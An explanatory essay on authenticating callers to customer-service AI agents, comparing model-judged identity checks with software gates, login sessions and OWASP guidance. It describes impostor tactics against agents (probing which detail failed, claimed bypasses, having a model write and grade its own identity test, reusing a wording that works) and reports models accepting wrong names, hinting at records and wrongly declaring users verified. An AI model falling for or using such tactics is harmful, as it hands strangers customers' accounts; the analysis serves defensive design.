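# Who verifies the caller: authentication outside the model versus the model's own judgement in service agents

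## Identity, permission and the four places where a caller can be checked

A service agent is a language model that talks to customers and acts on their accounts through tools. A tool is a function that the model can call and the surrounding software runs, such as looking up an order or freezing a bank card. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) describes banks that already route card requests through such agents and clinics that use them for patient intake. Almost everything useful that an agent does for a customer would be a serious mistake if done for a stranger, so something has to establish who is asking before the account changes.

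In model-judged verification, the model decides whether what the caller says is enough to establish who they are. The alternative is a deterministic authentication layer, which is ordinary software outside the model that authenticates the caller by fixed rules and records the result where the model cannot change it. The two can look identical to the customer, since both may start by asking for a name and a postcode, whether the answer then goes to the model or to the separate software.

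### One turn of a service agent

Suppose Dana has bought a lamp from an online shop. She is moving house, and the lamp, order 4471, has not shipped yet. She opens the shop's chat window and asks the agent to send it to her new address.

The model cannot do this directly, because it only takes in and puts out text (or sound, in some telephone agents, which changes little here). *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) shows how the rest of the system works. In this benchmark, one language model runs a shop's help desk and another plays the customer calling it. The models tested are long out of date, but later benchmarks still build on the design.

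At the start of the conversation, the software gives the model a policy in ordinary prose and a description of each of the shop's fifteen tools, followed by Dana's message. The model then produces either a reply or a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text that names a function and fills in its values. Here, the call names the address-change function and gives the order number and the new street. The software runs the function against the database and adds the result to the text in front of the model. The model then produces its next output, perhaps a message that the lamp will go to the new address. Dana sees only the model's replies, not the policy, the tool calls or their results.

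So the model can only propose a call. If the software checks the call before running it, that check applies regardless of what the model has concluded about the caller. Such a check is called a gate. If the software runs every well-formed call, the account's only protection is the model's conclusion about the caller. The model has little evidence for that conclusion, because Dana's claim to be Dana reaches it as a few typed words and it has no other channel for checking her passport.

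Designers enforce some rules in code and leave others to the model. In τ-bench, the code returns an error if a call names a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. For the rules on cancelling a flight, the benchmark's airline policy states that "The API does not check these for the agent". Identity checks can be handled either way.

### Identification, authentication and authorization

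Now someone else opens the same chat window, gives Dana's name and postcode, and asks for order 4471 to be sent to his own address. He may know these details because he used to share a flat with her, or because he read them on the label of one of her parcels.

Identification means stating which account or person one is talking about. The impostor has done this by naming Dana's account. Authentication means establishing that the caller is the person the account belongs to. Authorization means deciding what an authenticated person may do. Once authenticated, Dana may redirect her own order if it has not shipped, but not her neighbour's.

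The *Digital Identity Guidelines* by Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, which the American standards agency NIST published in final form in July 2025, define authentication more strictly. Under the definitions in their *Glossary*, a person authenticates by proving possession and control of an authenticator bound to the account, such as a password or a cryptographic device. The *Glossary* classes names, birth dates and addresses as "attributes". Dana does not control who knows her postcode. By this standard, neither she nor the impostor authenticates by typing the same two facts.

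Working systems can easily confuse identifying an account with authenticating a caller. Under the τ-bench shop policy, the model must authenticate customers by finding their user ID, either from an email address or from a name and zip code. In one published transcript, the simulated customer would rather not share his email in chat, so he gives his name and zip code. A lookup function returns an ID, and the model tells him that it has successfully authenticated him, though it has only identified an account. In another transcript, the customer cannot remember the order number, and the model finds the order from the customer's profile, so Dana's impostor would not even need to know the number 4471. Yao and colleagues deliberately kept their policies simpler than real ones, so this example does not represent an actual shop's controls, but the same mistake is just as easy to make in a real policy.

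### Design 1: the model reads the record and compares

Meyer and colleagues gave this design to Riley, the card-services agent of a fictional bank. A caller first gives the last four digits of a card, which the model uses to find the account. The caller then gives a name and either the address or the phone number on file. The model may open the account to check these answers, but under its policy it must not read anything back to the caller until the answers match.

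The model decides whether to accept the caller's identity after receiving everything the lookup returned, including the correct answers. The design requires this because the model would otherwise have nothing to compare the caller's answers with. A reviewing prompt in *The Verifier Tax* (2026) requires the reviewer to approve every identity search because that is how the agent gets the ID. The model therefore has the correct answers while it talks to someone who may be trying to guess them.

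If the agent makes a wrong match, nothing downstream stops the address change. An agent can also err by giving the caller a hint. Meyer and colleagues ran eleven voice agents through each scenario three times, for 33 calls per scenario. The agents handled blunt pressure well, passing all 33 calls in which the caller tried a branch-manager bypass and 29 of the 33 in which the caller claimed to have verified already. They passed only 13 of the 33 in which the caller probed for which detail had been wrong. If an agent turns Dana's impostor away but reveals that the postcode was right and the phone number was wrong, he knows which detail he still has to find.

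These rates warrant some caution because five of the eleven agents ran on gpt-4.1-mini, a small and now old model, and the grader was a single language model whose verdicts nobody had compared with human ones. A current flagship model may well do better, but it would still be able to see the record.

### Design 2: the model logs its verdict, and the other tools do not wait for it

Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, wrote a stricter policy for another fictional bank. The model fetches the customer's record and checks that the caller can give any two of date of birth, email, phone number and address. A full name or a user ID does not count. The model must then call a logging tool, which enters the verification in the bank's records. In a published trace, a customer who has lost a wallet gives an email address, a birth date and a phone number. The model fetches the record by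 email, logs the verification and then freezes two debit cards.

Asking for two of those four details would help Dana, because an impostor who knows her full address, from the flat or from a parcel label, would still need another. But the model still makes the decision, and it can see the record beforehand. The logging tool only stores the model's conclusion. Shi and colleagues do not describe the tool comparing the details itself, or the other tools being locked until a verification is logged. Order 4471 can therefore move because the model skipped the check, which leaves the log empty, or because it compared the details badly, which adds a false entry. The shop can catch a skipped check afterwards by listing account changes with no verification before them, but it can't tell a false entry from a true one unless the log also keeps what the caller said.

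This bank has dozens of tools that the model must "unlock" before use. The model unlocks a tool with its name, which it has to find in the bank's internal documents. Auditors could mistake this for a check on the caller because the word "unlock" appears throughout the traces, but unlocking does not depend on who is calling.

The τ-bench shop splits caller verification between software and the model. Its lookup function matches the name and zip code, but only the model ensures that the lookup happens first. The published code for exchanging items checks that the order exists and has arrived, that the replacement is in stock, and that the payment method belongs to the order's owner, but it takes no input identifying the caller.

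### Design 3: a tool compares, and the account tools stay locked until it succeeds

The same group at Veris AI that built Riley changed the arrangement two months later. In *VAmoS Part Deux*, by Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026), an agent named Rory answers a utility's billing line with sixteen tools. Rory asks for an account number, a full name and one further detail: the last four digits of a card, the postal code or the amount of the last bill. The model passes these to a verification tool, which does the comparison. The tool returns whether the details match and, after a failure, how many attempts remain, but not which detail was wrong. Three failures end verification for that call. Every account tool returns a refusal until verification succeeds, though the model can always transfer the caller to a person. After success, the tools work on the verified account and ignore any account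 number the model supplies.

Here the code decides whether to open the account, and the model's own reasoning cannot override it. Until then, the model can see only what the caller has told it, so it has no record to leak. It can still mishear a digit and use up one of an honest customer's attempts, or make up a reason for the failure, which the prompt forbids but no tool can prevent.

Meyer and colleagues report that the agent followed the restriction on account access and disclosure before verification in 99.0% of graded calls. This figure doesn't measure how often authentication succeeded, since a call in which the caller never verifies also passes if the agent discloses nothing and uses no account tool.

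### Design 4: the caller has logged in before the model receives a word

Dana signs in to the shop's website with her password and then opens the chat. The login system has already identified her account, and the chat software attaches that account to the conversation before passing on her first message. In NIST's vocabulary, she has an authenticated session and the chat software is a relying party, which means it acts on the login system's identification of her without making its own judgement.

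The login check happens before the model runs, so the model never needs Dana's password, her postcode or the text of any security question. If the impostor signs in as himself and types that he is Dana, a model that accepts this may well call him Dana for the rest of the conversation, but the tools still reach only his own orders, which do not include 4471. This protection depends on the tools taking the account from the session. If they take it from the model's tool call, the login protects very little.

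The model can still send Dana's lamp to a misspelt street or redirect the wrong one of her own orders. The login can also fail. The software accepts anyone who has Dana's password as Dana, and she can't prove who she is to it if she has forgotten the password. A telephone caller usually hasn't logged in at all.

### What "deterministic" promises

A deterministic check gives the same decision whenever it gets the same inputs. The decision may be wrong every time.

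Rory's verification tool, for example, compares names by Soundex, which keeps a name's first letter and reduces the rest to a rough code for its consonants, so that a speech recogniser's odd spellings do not shut people out. Soundex treats Dana, Donna and Diane as the same name, which can contribute to a false acceptance, where an impostor is treated as the account holder, though the caller must get the other details right too. It also rejects "Kamila" for "Camila" because the first letters differ, which can cause a false rejection, where the account holder is turned away. Of 4,200 calls, the tool verified 1,027 only through sound-alike matching. That figure is not a rate for either error, since such a match may just as well let in an honest caller whose name the software misspelt.

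Suppose the shop locks every account tool behind a verification tool that requires a name and a postcode. Dana's impostor would get in every time, even with the lock working perfectly, because he satisfies the rule the shop chose.

What the shop gets in return for fixed rules is an error it can find. Someone can read the rule, notice that a parcel label answers it, and change it once for every caller. A model's judgement is harder to pin down. Rory's testers gave each agent every task three times, and for the median agent 45 of the 100 tasks had both a pass and a failure. (The background noise also changed between attempts, and these are results for whole calls, of which identity is only a part.)

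A fixed rule gives consistent results only if its inputs are consistent. When a tool compares the caller's answers during the conversation, the model still passes those answers to the tool, and it may write the same name differently from one conversation to the next. A login completed before the conversation begins avoids this problem because it uses no input from the model.

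## Letting the model decide who the caller is: how it works and how it fails

When the model decides who the caller is, the designer writes the identity check as prose in the same policy that covers politeness and when to transfer a caller to a human. The model must apply the right instruction at the right moment.

### What the policy leaves to the model

Under the τ-bench shop policy, the agent authenticates a caller by finding their user ID, and an email address alone is enough to find it. Anyone who has ever received an email from Dana could therefore pass as Dana.

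The bank policy that Shi and colleagues wrote is stricter, and its extra steps show how much the model has to decide. The model first decides whether a request needs verification. It should verify callers only when it has to read or change their information in the bank's internal databases, so it should check someone who asks about their balance but not someone who asks about interest rates. It then chooses a lookup tool, since the policy's only instruction is to "call the appropriate read tools". Once it has matched two details and logged the result, it need not verify the caller again in the same conversation, so it relies on its own earlier verdict for the rest of the call.

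The caller needs to match only two details out of four and can choose any of the six possible pairs. Dana's former flatmate, who knows her birthday and still has her phone number, could pass as her. The choice of pairs helps forgetful customers but gives impostors more ways in. The passage also sets no limit on wrong answers, and it does not cover a caller who gets two details right and a third one wrong. The model has to decide such cases as they come up, unless one of the bank's roughly 700 internal documents covers them, and some of those documents do deal with verification workflows.

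The policy requires the model to verify callers before it accesses their information, but the model, like Riley, can only verify them by opening their records. The lookup is hard to avoid because the logging tool takes a user ID as an input. In the three sample tasks that Shi and colleagues publish, the simulated callers can give names, email addresses and birth dates, but they have no user IDs to give.

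A customer record usually holds more than the answers to the identity questions. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) includes a model's reasoning as it handles a refund. The model finds that the caller's email and billing address match the record. It cannot check the phone number the caller gave because the record has none, and it concludes that two matches are enough. The same record contains an internal risk level of "critical", a watchlist flag and notes about the customer's past refunds. The model correctly reasons that it should not share the notes or the flags. If the caller had been an impostor, the model would still have had access to the notes, and only its own judgement would have kept it from disclosing them.

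### What happens if the model skips the check

In the bank's sample tasks, the list of expected actions begins with the logging call, so a model that acts as expected logs before it acts on an account. A model that skipped the call could apparently still freeze the same cards, because Shi and colleagues don't describe any check that blocks the action until the log entry exists.

A designer can add a second model to catch an agent that skips the identity check. The reviewing prompt in *The Verifier Tax* instructs a reviewer to reject any tool call that would update the database while the user's "identity/email is not yet confirmed". This may well stop an agent that has forgotten the check altogether. But the reviewer is also a language model, working from the agent's plan and the proposed tool call, and it has no better evidence than the agent of who the caller is. The wording "identity/email"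 could also lead the reviewer to treat a confirmed email address as a confirmed person.

A buyer can learn little from benchmark scores about how often a model skips verification. Yao and colleagues score a conversation in τ-bench largely by comparing the database at the end with a target state. An identity lookup only reads the database, so an agent that redirects a customer's order without looking the customer up leaves the database in the same state as an agent that does the lookup first.

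*Veritas* (2026) tested the successor benchmark, τ²-bench, and found that the official checks accept an agent that skips one required step or gets one value slightly wrong about half the time. In 24 of the airline tasks, the reference solution changes nothing in the database, so an agent that does nothing passes the database comparison.

The bank tasks are somewhat better in this respect, because the logging tool writes an entry and a missing entry can show up in the final state, though a false entry would still look like a true one. In the three sample tasks, the simulated caller is the real customer and has the correct details, so an agent that accepted every caller would lose no points on them.

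### How often models miss a wrong name

*KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes 93 shop conversations that test whether a model turns away callers who should fail verification. Each simulated caller gives an email address that exists in the shop's records and a name that plainly belongs to somebody else. The shop's policy is stricter than the one in τ-bench, requiring the email, name and zip code to all match before the agent discloses or changes anything. The policy contains no warning that the model will encounter a mismatch.

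An agent succeeds if it explicitly notices the conflict and never exposes or alters protected data. A language model graded the conversations and human annotators checked the grades. The table gives the human-checked results.

| Model | Mismatched callers handled correctly |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 51% |
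| GLM-4.5-Air | 46% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 38% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 19% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12% |

These are poor results for a task that amounts to comparing two names, which a few lines of code could have done. Lyu and colleagues chose false names that were clearly unlike the true ones, so the models did not have to judge borderline spellings.

The figures need some discounting because each model had only one attempt at each conversation. An agent that turned the caller away without pointing out the mismatch would also count as a failure, so the rate of false acceptance may be lower than the table suggests. Several of the models are small, GPT-5.1 is no longer new, and none of the strongest closed models of 2026 were tested. Those could well do much better, but how much better is a guess, and the table gives some reason not to infer it from a model's general reputation. MiniMax-M3 was the best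 of the nine at refusing requests built on a false fact about the world, at 68%, but among the worst at spotting the wrong name. Extra time did not solve the problem either, since GLM-4.5-Air took the longest over the shop conversations and still failed more than half of them.

The misses probably happen because the email lookup succeeds. The tool returns a real customer and no error, so the conversation can continue as though the check were complete. The model will notice the mismatch only if it compares the name the caller gave with the one on the record. The agents that Meyer and colleagues tested held up well against callers who openly pressed them to skip verification. That pressure is a much more obvious reason to be careful than a wrong name given with a correct email address.

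Models also trust the customer too readily after the identity check. Shi and colleagues sorted the failed runs in their bank benchmark, which used models from late 2025, and found that about 4% of the failures came from taking the customer's word over the system's. In their example, the system had just reported that a dispute was still under review. The customer then claimed that the bank had approved all the disputes, and many agents went ahead with the credits without checking. This is the same mistake as with the wrong name, since the contradicting evidence was already in the conversation.

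Lyu and colleagues write that deployed systems should block such actions through deterministic authentication and permission checks, regardless of the model's judgement. They do not propose a better model as the solution.

### When the model writes the test as well

In all these designs the model has a record to compare the answers with. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (Abbas and Xu, 2026) examines what happens when it has none. The two Purdue University researchers told each of five assistants that they had helped develop it, and none accepted the claim on its own. They then asked each assistant to write ten questions that would distinguish a developer from an ordinary user. If the assistant agreed, they answered its questions and looked at what it concluded. They asked the four assistants they reached through ordinary chat interfaces to give one of three verdicts: verified, not verified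 or cannot verify.

They prepared the answers outside the model under test, from public information about the model family and general engineering knowledge. They never supplied a login, an employee record or any other credential.

| Assistant | Bare claim | Request for a test | Conclusion about identity | Claimed to see its own hidden settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Rejected | Wrote one | Cannot verify | No |
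| Claude | Rejected | Refused | Cannot verify | No |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Rejected | Wrote one | Verified | No |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Rejected | Wrote one | Verified | No |
| Llama 3.2 | Rejected | Wrote one | Verified | Yes |

Claude objected that it could ask about internal details but had no authoritative source to check the answers against. ChatGPT asked the questions but maintained that good answers would demonstrate knowledge, not identity. Qwen decided that the answers went beyond ordinary public knowledge, welcomed the user back and offered to help with the codebase. Mistral asked about an undisclosed dataset and private deployment details. It could not check the replies, but found them consistent with what a developer would know.

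Abbas and Xu set the procedure out in three steps, with M for the model, U for the user and R for the claimed role:

- M(R) → Q: the model turns the claimed role into questions.
- U(Q) → A: the user answers them.
- M(Q, A) → Auth(U, R): the model turns its own questions and the user's answers into a verdict that the user holds the role.

Only A comes from outside, and anybody could have written that text or got it from another model. The same model asks the questions, judges the answers and decides whether the caller's identity is established. Harder questions would not fix this, because the model has no independent list of right answers, and even a right answer would not be tied to one person. Abbas and Xu call the outcome "conversational false authentication", meaning that the model treats an identity as established although no trusted signal has established it.

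Abbas and Xu's study is small. They report one outcome per assistant, with no repeated runs, and don't give the versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Llama 3.2 is an old model. The claim they tested was about being a developer, which is a more unusual thing to tell a chatbot than "I'm a customer". The assistants also had no tools to misuse.

The researchers also found no sign that the false verdict gave the caller more access. When they asked Qwen and Mistral whether verified status brought any, both answered that it did not. A model's description of what it would do is weaker evidence than an actual refusal. Llama did refuse to give out server names or API keys, even though it claimed to see its own runtime settings and a cloud deployment. It was actually running on a Windows machine.

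An ordinary customer check is less circular than this, because the shop's record supplies answers that the model did not make up. But suppose the man who wants Dana's lamp says he has a new phone and has lost the old email account, and offers to answer questions about past orders instead. If the model agrees, it chooses the questions and decides how good the answers have to be. A former flatmate of Dana's may answer well just by remembering what was in the living room.

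Abbas and Xu also worry about how the surrounding software uses the model's verdict. A mistaken "verified" in a chat window does little by itself, but it becomes dangerous when an application copies it into the agent's memory, a tool call or an access decision, where it is treated as an established fact. The logging tool in Shi and colleagues' bank makes such a copy by design. Abbas and Xu recommend storing an issuer, a level of assurance and an expiry date with every recorded identity, and making sure that generated text can never create the issuer or raise the assurance. An auditor could then see immediately from the log which verifications had no source except the model.

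### The case for the model's judgement

Model-judged verification can still be a reasonable choice, partly because it takes little work to set up. The shop writes a paragraph of policy and gives the agent a lookup tool, which the agent probably needs anyway. Nobody has to connect the chat to a login system, and on the telephone there may be no login system to connect to.

The saving is smaller than it appears, though, because Rory, the utility agent, does not use a login either. Its comparison tool and locked account tools take some extra work to build, but far less than integrating an identity provider.

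A better argument for letting the model decide is that it can handle the way people actually talk. In a sample call from *IHBench* (2026), a benchmark of how voice agents recover from interruptions, a caller gives her date of birth as "November second, nineteen eighty four". The database probably stores it as digits. A model can easily match the two, whereas code has to parse the speech and can get it wrong. The model could also decide that "Kamila" in a transcript is the Camila on file, which Rory's sound-alike rule cannot do.

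A comparison by Meyer and colleagues gives a rough idea of the trade-off, although it concerns grading calls rather than verifying callers. Ordinary code and a language model made the same 744 checks on 97 of Rory's calls. When the researchers reviewed the disagreements, the model was right in 7 and the code in 8, so neither was clearly more accurate on this small sample. All of the code's errors came from parsing speech, while the model's errors included missed evidence and inconsistent verdicts.

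The system can keep much of this tolerance even if the model does not make the decision. The model can turn the spoken date into digits and pass them to a fixed comparison. The designer gives up the leniency in cases like Kamila's, where the model would have overruled a strict match. That leniency will sometimes spare an honest customer a second call, but an impostor can benefit from it just as easily, and nobody can tell in advance how lenient the model will be.

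Models also explain the check well. In the IHBench sample, the caller objects to giving her date of birth when she has already given a case number. The agent explains that it uses both to match her record and protect her privacy, and she goes along with it, a little impatiently. A list of fixed prompts would probably have handled her worse, but the agent could have given the same explanation while a separate tool did the comparison. The agent also confirms that the case number "matches our records" before it has verified her, and a patient impostor could collect small hints like this.

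A model can notice when a caller's story doesn't make sense, and this seems to be the advantage that is hardest to reproduce in code. Suppose the caller gives Dana's name, postcode and phone number correctly, then asks what is in the order and whether it could go to a parcel locker this afternoon. A person at a help desk might still wonder why Dana has forgotten that she bought a lamp. A rule that checks three details can't take that doubt into account, but a model can. ChatGPT and Claude showed something close to this good sense when they declined to treat knowing someone's details as proof of identity.

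Models may not do this reliably. The nine tested in KC-Bench failed between 27% and 88% of conversations in which the discrepancy was a plainly wrong name, and an odd request from a caller with all the right answers is surely harder to catch. Still, wrongly doubting a caller does much less harm than wrongly accepting one. An honest Dana loses a few minutes if the model hands her to a person after she has passed a fixed check, but she may lose the lamp if it lets in a caller who should have failed.

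## Deciding which identity decisions to take away from the model

A designer who knows that the model will sometimes accept the wrong caller can try to improve the model or limit the damage its mistakes can cause. Security guidance mostly recommends limiting the damage. A common reference is *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in the 2025 list of ten risks for language model applications from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security advice for software developers. OWASP uses "excessive agency" to mean giving a model functions, permissions or autonomy it does not need, which lets its faulty or manipulated output cause damage.

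OWASP's definition applies regardless of what made the output faulty. The model may have misread an ordinary sentence or been manipulated by a prompt injection, which is text that changes a model's behaviour against the deployer's wishes. Dana's impostor can succeed without either if the model believes him.

### Three root causes

OWASP traces the weakness to excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. A shop can easily have all three.

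Functionality is excessive when a tool can do more than the job requires. In OWASP's example, a developer wants an agent to read documents and picks a tool that can also change and delete them. The shop would make the same mistake if its agent only had to redirect orders but had a general tool for editing customer records. An impostor who got past the model could then change Dana's email address as well as take her lamp.

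Permissions are excessive when a tool has too much access to the systems behind it. In one of OWASP's examples, which closely resembles a service agent, an extension meant to fetch the current user's documents connects to the document store through a privileged account that can open every user's files. The connection doesn't identify the user, so the store will return any file the extension requests. Likewise, if the shop's order tool connects to the order database as "the shop", the database will let it move anybody's order.

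Autonomy is excessive when a high-impact action goes ahead without an independent check. OWASP's example is an extension that deletes a user's documents without asking the user to confirm. Asking for confirmation assumes that the person confirming is the account holder. It would protect Dana from a model that had misheard her street, but it would not stop the impostor, who would also confirm that he wants the lamp.

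Most of OWASP's remedies follow directly from the causes: fewer tools, narrower tools, fewer permissions, and human approval for high-impact actions. Two others matter more for identity. The first is to run each action "in the context of that specific user", with the least privilege necessary. In OWASP's example, the user logs in through OAuth, a standard that lets an application act for a user within stated limits. The second is to have the downstream system decide whether an action is allowed, checking every request against the security policy (complete mediation). The order system would check at each tool call whether this customer may move this order, even if it had approved a similar call earlier.

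OWASP lists logging and rate limits separately because they only reduce the damage.

### From authorization to authentication

Nearly all of this advice is about authorization. OWASP warns against letting a model decide whether an action is allowed, but it doesn't give the same warning about letting a model decide who the user is. A designer could follow the whole list and still have the model judge who is calling and supply the customer's ID. When the impostor calls, the model supplies Dana's ID. The order system correctly finds that Dana may redirect order 4471 and redirects it, even though the caller isn't Dana.

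Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder recognised this dependency in their account of complete mediation in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They wrote that checking every access implies "a foolproof method of identifying the source of every request". They also advised scepticism about systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check. The bank agent in τ-Knowledge does this when it relies on its own logged verdict for the rest of a conversation. A login session also reuses an earlier result, but software produced that result and can revoke it.

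The argument also extends to authentication, because a model that checks callers against the record, as Riley does, needs access to every customer's record before the caller is identified. The lookup can't yet run in an authenticated user's context, so it has to run with the shop's own privileges. A designer who lets the model verify callers therefore can't follow OWASP's advice about user context at the step where it matters most.

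This access isn't excessive as long as the model needs it to verify callers. But the shop can give that job to a separate tool, as Rory's designers did. The tool still needs access to every customer's details, but an impostor can't persuade it to do anything except compare those details with his answers.

### The confused deputy

The weakness is much older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy described an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so it had permission to write there. The same directory held the company's billing records.

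A customer could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One customer named the billing file, which he had no permission to change. The operating system checked the compiler's permission to write to that file, which was valid, and let it overwrite the billing records.

A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its own permissions for someone who lacks them. In the original example, a compiler had some permissions from its customer and others from the company that ran it, and it couldn't tell the operating system which to use for a particular write. A service agent whose tools run with the shop's privileges is in the same position, because the order system receives only a request from the shop's agent to move an order.

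The customer didn't have to persuade the compiler of anything. Its programmers could have made it refuse to write to the billing file, but they would have had to think of every other sensitive file too. Hardy preferred capabilities, access rights that a program passes along with a request. The customer would hand the compiler the right to write to one file, and he could hand over only a right he already had. The shop can do something similar by running each tool call with the authority of the customer's login. The impostor's login gives him no authority over order 4471, however convincing he is.

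The UK's National Cyber Security Centre applied Hardy's idea to language models in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) and called them "inherently confusable" deputies. A model receives its deployer's instructions and a stranger's message as one stream of text, and it doesn't reliably keep the two apart. The Centre recommends safeguards outside the model, such as keeping privileged tools away from a model that reads text from outsiders. A caller to a service agent is an outsider until authenticated, so a strict reading of this advice would keep the agent's account tools locked until then.

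### What OWASP changed in 2026

OWASP published a new edition of its LLM Top 10 in early August 2026, and excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. The entry itself changed little. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* gives the same definition and three root causes as the previous edition. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, by the security-testing firm Citadelo, reports that the remedies also changed little and still include running tools in the context of the user rather than the agent.

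The new edition assumes more explicitly that the model will fail. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that the project leads tell developers to "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Steve Wilson, who founded the list, similarly calls for enforceable controls on what AI systems can access, decide and do. *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do* (Constantin, 2026) summarises his practical advice, which includes keeping requests inside the user's own limited identity and placing a "policy enforcement point" (in a service agent, a gate) between the model and everything downstream.

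Another entry in the 2026 list concerns "hidden context", OWASP's term for the material a model receives but the user is not meant to see, including its standing instructions. According to an SC Media article produced with OWASP, hidden context should not be the only control for authorization or policy enforcement. An instruction to verify callers before opening their accounts is hidden context, so if the shop has no other safeguard, it is going against this advice.

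Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) notes that the excessive agency entry now also refers readers to OWASP's separate list for agentic applications. OWASP first published that list in December 2025 for models that act through tools, so it covers service agents too. Its third item is "Identity and Privilege Abuse". *OWASP ASI03 Explained*, from the audit firm Zealynx, says the risk arises when agents share an identity across users, or when tools inherit more privileges than they should have. *OWASP ASI03*, from the security vendor PointGuard AI, recommends short-lived credentials limited to one task, with a separate authorization for each action.

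Such a credential could let the agent move Dana's unshipped orders for the next ten minutes and do nothing else. But the software that issues it still has to verify that Dana is the one asking. Much of the advice on agent identity explains how to establish which agent is making a request, but a shop could establish that without knowing who is talking to the agent.

None of this guidance includes measurements of how well its advice works. OWASP's new ranking gives 75% of the weight to a vote among practitioners and 25% to incident data. The project collected 7,714 incidents from public databases, and 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Help Net Security reports that the vote and the data agreed about excessive agency. That agreement is some evidence that the problem is real, but it doesn't show how many fewer accounts a shop would lose by moving authentication out of the model.

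OWASP kept prompt injection in first place, although it would have fallen off the list on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect": security teams work so hard on the problem that few successful attacks reach the databases. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if few attackers had tried or if victims had kept quiet. Some of the people giving this advice, including Wilson, an executive at Exabeam, also work for companies that sell security products. The case for taking identity decisions away from the model rests mainly on the reasoning about access and confused deputies, and it would be just as strong if the entry were still in sixth place.

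### What a small error rate adds up to

Suppose the model accepts 0.5% of impostors. That rate is probably optimistic. Even the best model in KC-Bench failed with 27% of the mismatched callers, though those failures may not all have been false acceptances.

If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − 0.005)ⁿ.

| What the impostor does | Calculation | Result |
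|---|---|---|
| Tries one account 200 times | 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ | 63% chance of getting in |
| Tries one account until it locks after three tries | 1 − 0.995³ | 1.5% chance of getting in |
| Tries each of 10,000 accounts once | 10,000 × 0.005 | About 50 accounts |
| Tries each of 10,000 accounts three times | 10,000 × 0.0149 | About 149 accounts |

A lockout that counts failures per account helps Dana a great deal if the impostor wants her account in particular. Rory's limit of three failures applies only to a single call, so an impostor could make 200 tries in 67 calls. But counting per account also lets a stranger lock Dana out by failing three times in her name.

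The lockout doesn't protect the shop if the impostor tries each account only once, because no account reaches its limit. The shop would have to count attempts across accounts, perhaps by device or telephone number. If it allowed 20 attempts an hour from one source, 10,000 attempts would take about three weeks. That gives the shop time to notice, but an impostor with many devices could go much faster. This is why OWASP treats rate limits as a way to contain damage.

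The calculation also assumes that each try is independent, which is optimistic from the shop's point of view. A person at a help desk who falls for a story may be more careful next time, and a colleague may not fall for it. Every conversation with the agent uses the same model, with no record of earlier callers unless the shop adds one. An impostor who finds a wording that works can reuse it on the next account.

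In an extreme case, 0.5% of possible wordings always work and the rest never do. An impostor who picks wordings at random still succeeds 0.5% of the time, so a test with random wordings would measure the same error rate as before. On average he fails 199 times before finding a wording that works. If he then uses it on every remaining account, he gets into about 9,800 of the 10,000 instead of 50.

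Real models fall between these cases, because the same wording can work in one conversation and fail in the next. Dependence can also help the shop if an impostor keeps repeating a wording that never works, but the shop can't count on that.

### How a fixed check compares

A fixed check has a different kind of error rate, which depends on who has the required evidence and how easily others can guess it. If the shop requires a name and a postcode, Dana's former flatmate, who knows both, passes on his first try. A caller who doesn't know her postcode and keeps giving the same wrong one will fail 200 times out of 200, whatever story he tells.

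The impostor who makes one try on each of 10,000 accounts can expect 0.01 successes against a random six-digit code that the shop sends to each customer's phone. That is about a 1% chance of getting into any account at all. He can expect one success if the check asks for the last four digits of a card. If it asks for names and postcodes and he has bought a stolen list of them, he gets into all 10,000 accounts, so the fixed check does far worse than a 0.5% failure rate.

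The model may not do any better against the stolen list, though. If its policy is to accept a name and a postcode, it will normally let in anyone who has both. Its own errors add to the risk from weak evidence, except when it treats a caller with all the right answers as suspicious.

Suppose that the model and the fixed check require the same evidence, and that nobody guesses it by luck. Let *k* be the share of impostors who have the evidence. Let *e* be the chance that the model accepts an impostor who lacks it, and *d* the chance that the model's suspicion stops one who has it. The share of impostors who get in is then:

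- with the fixed check alone, *k*;
- with the model alone, *k*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *k*)*e*;
- with the fixed check first and a model that can only refuse afterwards, *k*(1 − *d*).

The model alone beats the fixed check only if *kd* is greater than (1 − *k*)*e*. If *e* is 0.5% and 1% of impostors hold the evidence, the model would have to stop about half of those impostors. If 10% hold the evidence, it would have to stop only 4.5% of them. The model's judgement is therefore more useful when the evidence is weak, but in that case the shop should probably ask for better evidence.

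Requiring callers to pass both authentication outside the model and the model's own judgement never lets in more impostors than either check alone. The designer can therefore let the model flag an odd story without letting it grant access to an account.

A limit on failed attempts that is reasonable for a secret code can be far too high for a model's judgement. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* allow up to 100 consecutive failed attempts on one account. An attacker who makes 100 different guesses at a random six-digit code has a 0.01% chance of success. If a model wrongly accepts 0.5% of attempts, and its errors are independent, an attacker with 100 attempts has a 39% chance of success.

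### Who should decide, action by action

The shop should ask for more evidence of identity when a mistake is hard to undo or when an action would give an impostor further access. Sending a refund to the card that paid for the lamp gives an impostor very little, but sending it to a new card gives him the money. Changing the login email is worse, because the new address may receive password resets, and whoever controls it can then do everything else in the table while appearing to be the real customer.

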